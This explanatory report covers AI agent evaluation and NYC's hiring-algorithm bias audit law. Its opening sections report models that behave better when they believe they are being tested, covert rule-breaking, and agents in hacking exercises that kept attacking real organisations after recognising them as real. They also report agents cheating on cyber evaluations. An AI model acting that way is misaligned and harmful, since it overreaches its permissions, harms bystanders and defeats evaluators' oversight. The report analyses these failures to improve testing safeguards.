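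Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it believes are tests (*a*) and 5% of the tasks it believes are real (*b*). If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will observe misconduct in 1.8% of all tests. If it mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 4.6% of real tasks, about two and a half times the rate observed in testing.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evidence of this problem. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that training OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly reduced covert actions in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

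The incidents with Irregular show that the belief can also make behaviour worse. In a hacking exercise, the agent is told to attack, and if it thinks its target is fictional, it has no obvious reason to hold back. *a* can then be larger than *b* in the formula.

Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, but carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The newest, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application, but stopped when it concluded that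 the organisation was real.

Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and found different clues, so the order could easily be a coincidence. It is also hard to know what a model believed. AISI's initial analysis of its own incident found mixed evidence on whether the agents thought their actions were real.

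A controlled experiment would run the same model on the same simulated task several times and vary only the evidence that the target is real. Evaluators could then estimate *a* and *b* separately. They would have to keep out unintended clues, which is difficult. In April, AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and found that it could identify the institute by name, infer the identity of one of its human operators and reconstruct part of the institute's research history.

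Tests can also miss behaviour simply because they are short. Anthropic reviewed the behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, for 24 hours before allowing wider internal use. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long tasks on a network are hard to cover in a day. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues more broadly that a model that behaves well under one kind of oversight may not do so under another, with different tools, incentives or monitoring.

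### Why test in a laboratory at all?

These problems are a reason to make laboratory tests safer, but not to abandon them. Researchers in Dane County could let a court carry on and count new arrests, but evaluators can't release an agent and count the blackouts to estimate the chance that it will disable a power grid. They need evidence about catastrophic harm before it first occurs, and much of that evidence has to come from closed tests of the skills and early steps that such harm would require.

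Agent tests can produce useful results without harming anyone. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. A hospital can use that finding to improve its defences without waiting for an attack.

A failed attack in a laboratory is weak evidence that a model is safe. AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power, so a well-funded attacker might succeed where a tester's agent reached its computing limit. A successful result can also mislead evaluators, because an agent that gets the answer by an unintended route may lack the skill the test was meant to measure. AISI found such cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

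Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations for several weeks after the incidents. This protected bystanders, but Anthropic also learned less about its models from outside testers.

### Looking for hazards in the whole arrangement

The model was only one part of what went wrong in the July incidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers focus too much on making components reliable, when accidents can happen even if no component fails. They draw on systems safety, the branch of engineering behind the three layers of testing that Weidinger and colleagues proposed.

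In the AISI incident, the parts of the test setup worked as AISI had configured them, apart from faulty instructions in some runs, but the combination was dangerous. The sandbox protected the institute's other systems, and AISI had deliberately kept internet access on and the filters off.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from systems safety, looks for such combinations in advance. An analyst:

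1. lists the losses to prevent, such as injury or theft of data
2. identifies the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to a loss
3. draws the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back
4. asks how each action could be unsafe: someone omits it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it too early or too late, or stops too soon or continues for too long
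5. looks for the causes, including false beliefs about what is happening.

In a simplified example of a hacking test, the loss is that an outside organisation loses data or control of its systems. The hazard is that the agent can reach a system whose owner has not agreed to the test. The developer sets the contractor's terms and writes the agent's instructions, the contractor runs the test environment, and the agent acts on whatever it can reach. The contractor and the developer receive logs, but they get no feedback from the outside organisation because it doesn't know about the test.

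| Who | Action | How it could be unsafe | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tells the contractor to block internet access | Omits it | Each company thinks the other has dealt with it |
| Contractor | Starts the test | Starts before checking the connection | Staff rely on a check of an older set-up |
| Agent | Attacks a target | Attacks a real organisation | Its instructions say there is no internet access |
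| Developer or contractor | Stops the test | Stops too late | Nobody reads the logs while the agent is working |
| Outside organisation | Reports an intrusion | Reports it too late, or not at all | It doesn't notice, or can't tell who is responsible |

Most of these causes are false beliefs or missing information, which a better model would not necessarily correct. The analysis also suggests remedies that don't depend on the agent's judgement. The contractor could test whether the internet can be reached from inside the sandbox before every run, and software could stop the run as soon as the agent contacts an address that is not on an approved list.

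STPA does not show how likely each row is, so it can't replace tests that measure rates. It also depends on the analysts' imagination. Kroll and colleagues warn that people's assumptions about a system often cover fewer behaviours than the system is capable of, and agents are good at finding routes that nobody considered. The table is also easy to write after the incidents. In a fair trial of the method, analysts would list the hazards of several planned tests and then compare their lists with what went wrong.

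### Who checks the testers?

Adding a second safeguard helps most when the two fail for different reasons. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) gives the example of a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI system that spots 70%. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). But if the AI misses everything the person misses, together they still miss 20%, the same as the person alone.

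The same calculation applies to a contractor's network check and a developer's log review. In Anthropic's tests, both safeguards were weaker because both companies wrongly believed that the agents had no internet access. Neither company validated the connections carefully enough or monitored the logs in real time.

An organisational safety audit looks for this kind of weakness by examining who is responsible for each safeguard, whether staff can stop a test, and what happened after earlier near misses. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior roles for safety staff, traceable decisions and critical self-examination after near misses. They also warn that audits and documentation can become rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. For example, an auditor who only confirmed that Anthropic and Irregular had a written rule against internet access would have missed the open connection.

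Anthropic and AISI have both sought independent reviews from METR. Anthropic said it was discussing giving METR access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. Such a review can correct a company's account of an incident, but it starts after the damage is done. The transcripts of Anthropic's earliest incidents existed in April, but nobody identified the problem until late July.

An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works at a developer with ongoing access to its systems, could read such records much earlier. That would help only if the evaluator could see contractors' tests as well as the developer's own, and had the authority to stop a run. An evaluator who needs the developer's permission to publish, or whose employer depends on the developer's fees, may be slow to report bad news.

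Bystanders often can't protect themselves, so they need someone to act for them. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and contacted the organisations on Monday 27 July. That is a long wait for a company whose passwords an agent has taken. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when testers must stop, and how quickly they must report an incident. It would also help to set a firm deadline for telling victims and name a person responsible for meeting it.

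## New York City's hiring law: an audit required of employers

AI developers largely decide for themselves how to test their agents, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain software for bias before they use it to help decide whom to hire or promote. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms when enforcement began in July 2023.

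### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement (New York City, 2021). *The Rules of the City of New York* later narrowed "substantially" to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

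The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers early screening as well as final decisions, but not software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply. The employer is responsible for the audit, even if the software's vendor arranges it. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but doesn't need the city's approval.

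Employers must renew the audit every year and publish a summary on their website. The summary must show how often the tool selected people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit, so it does not bar an employer from continuing to use a tool whose audit suggests discrimination. Other laws do prohibit discrimination, and a different city agency handles those complaints. Under Local Law 144, employers face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for using a tool without an audit or the required notices.

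### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further. Like statistical parity in Amsterdam's welfare model, the ratio compares only how often groups are selected, not who was suitable.

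A ratio of 0.75 can easily be due to chance when the sample is small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 with 100 men and 100 women, and from 0.66 to 0.85 with 1,000 of each. DCWP has set no specific requirement for statistical significance.

For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the impact ratio, which is the lower share divided by the higher, is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5% / 15%, or 0.33. Before enforcement began, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) warned in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the distribution of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, which later conducted many of the audits.

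### Pooled and missing data

An audit can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. In this invented example, only Employer A selects women less often than men:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 320 of 800 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 0.95 |

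Employer A can publish the 0.95 because it contributed data to the pool. An employer using the tool for the first time can publish it without having contributed any data. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

Missing data can also make the impact ratio misleading. Suppose a tool selected 40% of men and 36 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the true rate for women would be 36 / 150, or 24%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.43.

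Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Using the same kind of worst case, they calculated that 70% of the published impact ratios could really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these people had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

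Employers know whom the tool selected, so they could reduce this uncertainty without asking applicants for more information. If the tool selected 15 of the 50 people in the example and the men's rate stays at 40%, the possible range narrows to between 0.67 and 1.11. The law does not require employers to publish how many of those 50 people the tool selected.

Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids very unreliable ratios, but as a result audits often contain no results for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants. If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP sets no standard. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so the results don't measure how the tool treats people.

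### What the audit leaves out

The audit doesn't check whether the tool predicts good work. Given enough applicants, a tool that picked them at random would have impact ratios close to 1 but would be useless. Usefulness is difficult to test because an employer sees the performance only of the people it hires, a problem known as selective labels. Employers can also misuse an accurate prediction. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives the example of an employer that predicts someone will leave the job early and treats this as evidence of a lack of diligence, although people also leave because of poor conditions or better offers.

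People who never apply don't appear in the ratio either. If an advertising algorithm shows a vacancy mostly to men, and the screening tool then selects 40% of the men and 40% of the women who apply, the audit will find no disparity.

The law requires audits to test for bias only by sex, race and ethnicity, not by age, disability or pregnancy. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) reached its first settlement in a case of algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit that met only the law's minimum requirements would not have detected this bias.

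The law also doesn't require employers to measure how their recruiters behave without the tool, so an applicant who learns that a tool's impact ratio is 0.75 can't tell whether a human reviewer would be fairer. Amsterdam did make that comparison and found that its caseworkers were biased too.

### Recruiters who see a biased recommendation

A tool's effect also depends on what recruiters do with its output. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) note that the rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process. In practice, auditors have examined only the tools.

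A 2025 experiment at the University of Washington suggests that recruiters may adopt a tool's bias instead of correcting it. Researchers asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI system. The résumés were of comparable quality, with names and affiliations that signalled each candidate's race, and the researchers controlled which racial group the system favoured. People chose candidates from different groups at equal rates without AI, but with a biased system they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, as *BiasLab* (2026) also reports.

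The 90% figure is the largest effect, not the average. The participants were also choosing between similar candidates for jobs that didn't exist, so they had little reason to disagree with the system. A recruiter who has to work with the new employee might look more closely. In Dane County, where the commissioner had other information and was deciding about real defendants, the risk score changed his decisions only modestly. Automation bias probably depends a lot on what else the decision-maker knows.

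The experiment also found that people sometimes followed the system even when they considered its recommendations unimportant. That is a problem for a law that applies only when an employer gives a tool's output more weight than anything else. A company might never commission an audit because it sincerely believes its recruiters treat a ranking as a minor factor, when in fact they follow it in choosing most of the people they interview.

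### Silence that nobody can interpret

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as job seekers would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Eleven employers had published both.

The search found no audit for 373 employers, about 95% of those checked, but this doesn't show that they broke the law. They may not use a covered tool, may have decided that their tool is outside the law's scope, or may have put the audit where nobody could find it. The compliance rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all 373 used a covered tool, to 100%, if none did. The search can't narrow this range, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

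They also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Those answers are hard to check because two companies can use identical software but have different obligations if they describe its role in their decisions differently.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year ($1,500 × 365), and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a related study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although the auditors said many tools on the market fall below that level. This difference is consistent with selective publication but doesn't prove it.

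Results were less favorable in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, where 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. But an audit can report more than a dozen ratios, some for small groups, so one low ratio is weak evidence of discrimination.

### The Comptroller's review

A regulator with access to employers' records could resolve some of this uncertainty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 that called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

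DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Rejected applicants may also not know that a tool was involved, which makes it hard for them to complain.

DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These are not confirmed violations, but a few borderline cases can't explain the difference. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether there were violations. Because it started from published audits, it also couldn't find employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

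### What has changed since

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026) still described tighter enforcement as conditional on the agency carrying out the recommendations. Local Law 25, in the New York City Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026*, also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

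Illinois and Connecticut regulate employers' use of AI without requiring an audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if the AI has been audited. Employers must also tell employees about the AI, but the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut's law, which applies from October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires written notices instead of an audit. Connecticut courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

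### The European Union's broader duties

The EU's AI Act classifies software for screening or evaluating job candidates as high-risk because of its purpose. A developer can claim an exemption for a tool with a minor role, but not if the tool profiles people, as software that scores candidates usually does. An employer therefore can't escape the rules by saying it gives the score little weight. Wright and colleagues recommend much the same approach for New York.

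Developers of high-risk systems must test them and examine their assumptions about what the data measure, a question that New York's audit ignores. But the developer of a hiring tool can assess its own compliance, whereas New York requires an outsider. The Act also has three provisions about evaluating a system in use:

| Provision | Who carries it out | What it involves | Private employer's hiring tool |
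|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Organisation using the system | Before first use, describe who will be affected, the likely harms and the human oversight | Usually exempt |
| Monitoring after sale | Developer | Collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use | Covered |
| Testing in real conditions | Developer | Before sale, try the system on people who consent, under an approved plan | Allowed, not required |

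The impact assessment mainly applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain decisions about credit and insurance. A city government that screened job applicants with AI would have to do one, but a bank using AI to hire cashiers normally would not.

Monitoring after sale could reveal how recruiters use a ranking, but only if the developer asks about it and employers share the data. Testing in real conditions could include a randomised trial like Dane County's. The Act requires that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs in such a test, so an employer might have to reconsider applicants the tool ranked too low.

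None of this has yet produced evidence about hiring. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### The case for a narrow audit

The delay strengthens the case for a narrow audit, since a broad one may never be carried out. Calculating an impact ratio takes only a few counts and a division, and an outsider can check the arithmetic. But two organisations assessing the same tool's effect on fundamental rights could produce reports that nobody can compare. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who conduct audits under the New York law, favours fixed criteria that an auditor can check. It does not treat the ratio as sufficient,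 however, and its criteria also cover how a company manages its tools and assesses their risks.

Despite their criticism, Wright and colleagues believe the law could do some good by making employers measure their tools and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That would reduce algorithmic bias, but discrimination would fall only if the people who replaced the tool were fairer. The law has also given researchers 116 audits to examine, most of which would probably not be public without it.

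The evidence supports a narrow calculation more than it supports this law. Even the simple formula caused confusion, as 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. A more serious problem is that outsiders can check a published ratio but not whether a company that published none should have done so. The city could fix this without a broader audit by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no scoring or ranking software. It could also require each audit to report the employer's own results separately from the pooled ones, at the cut-off its recruiters use.
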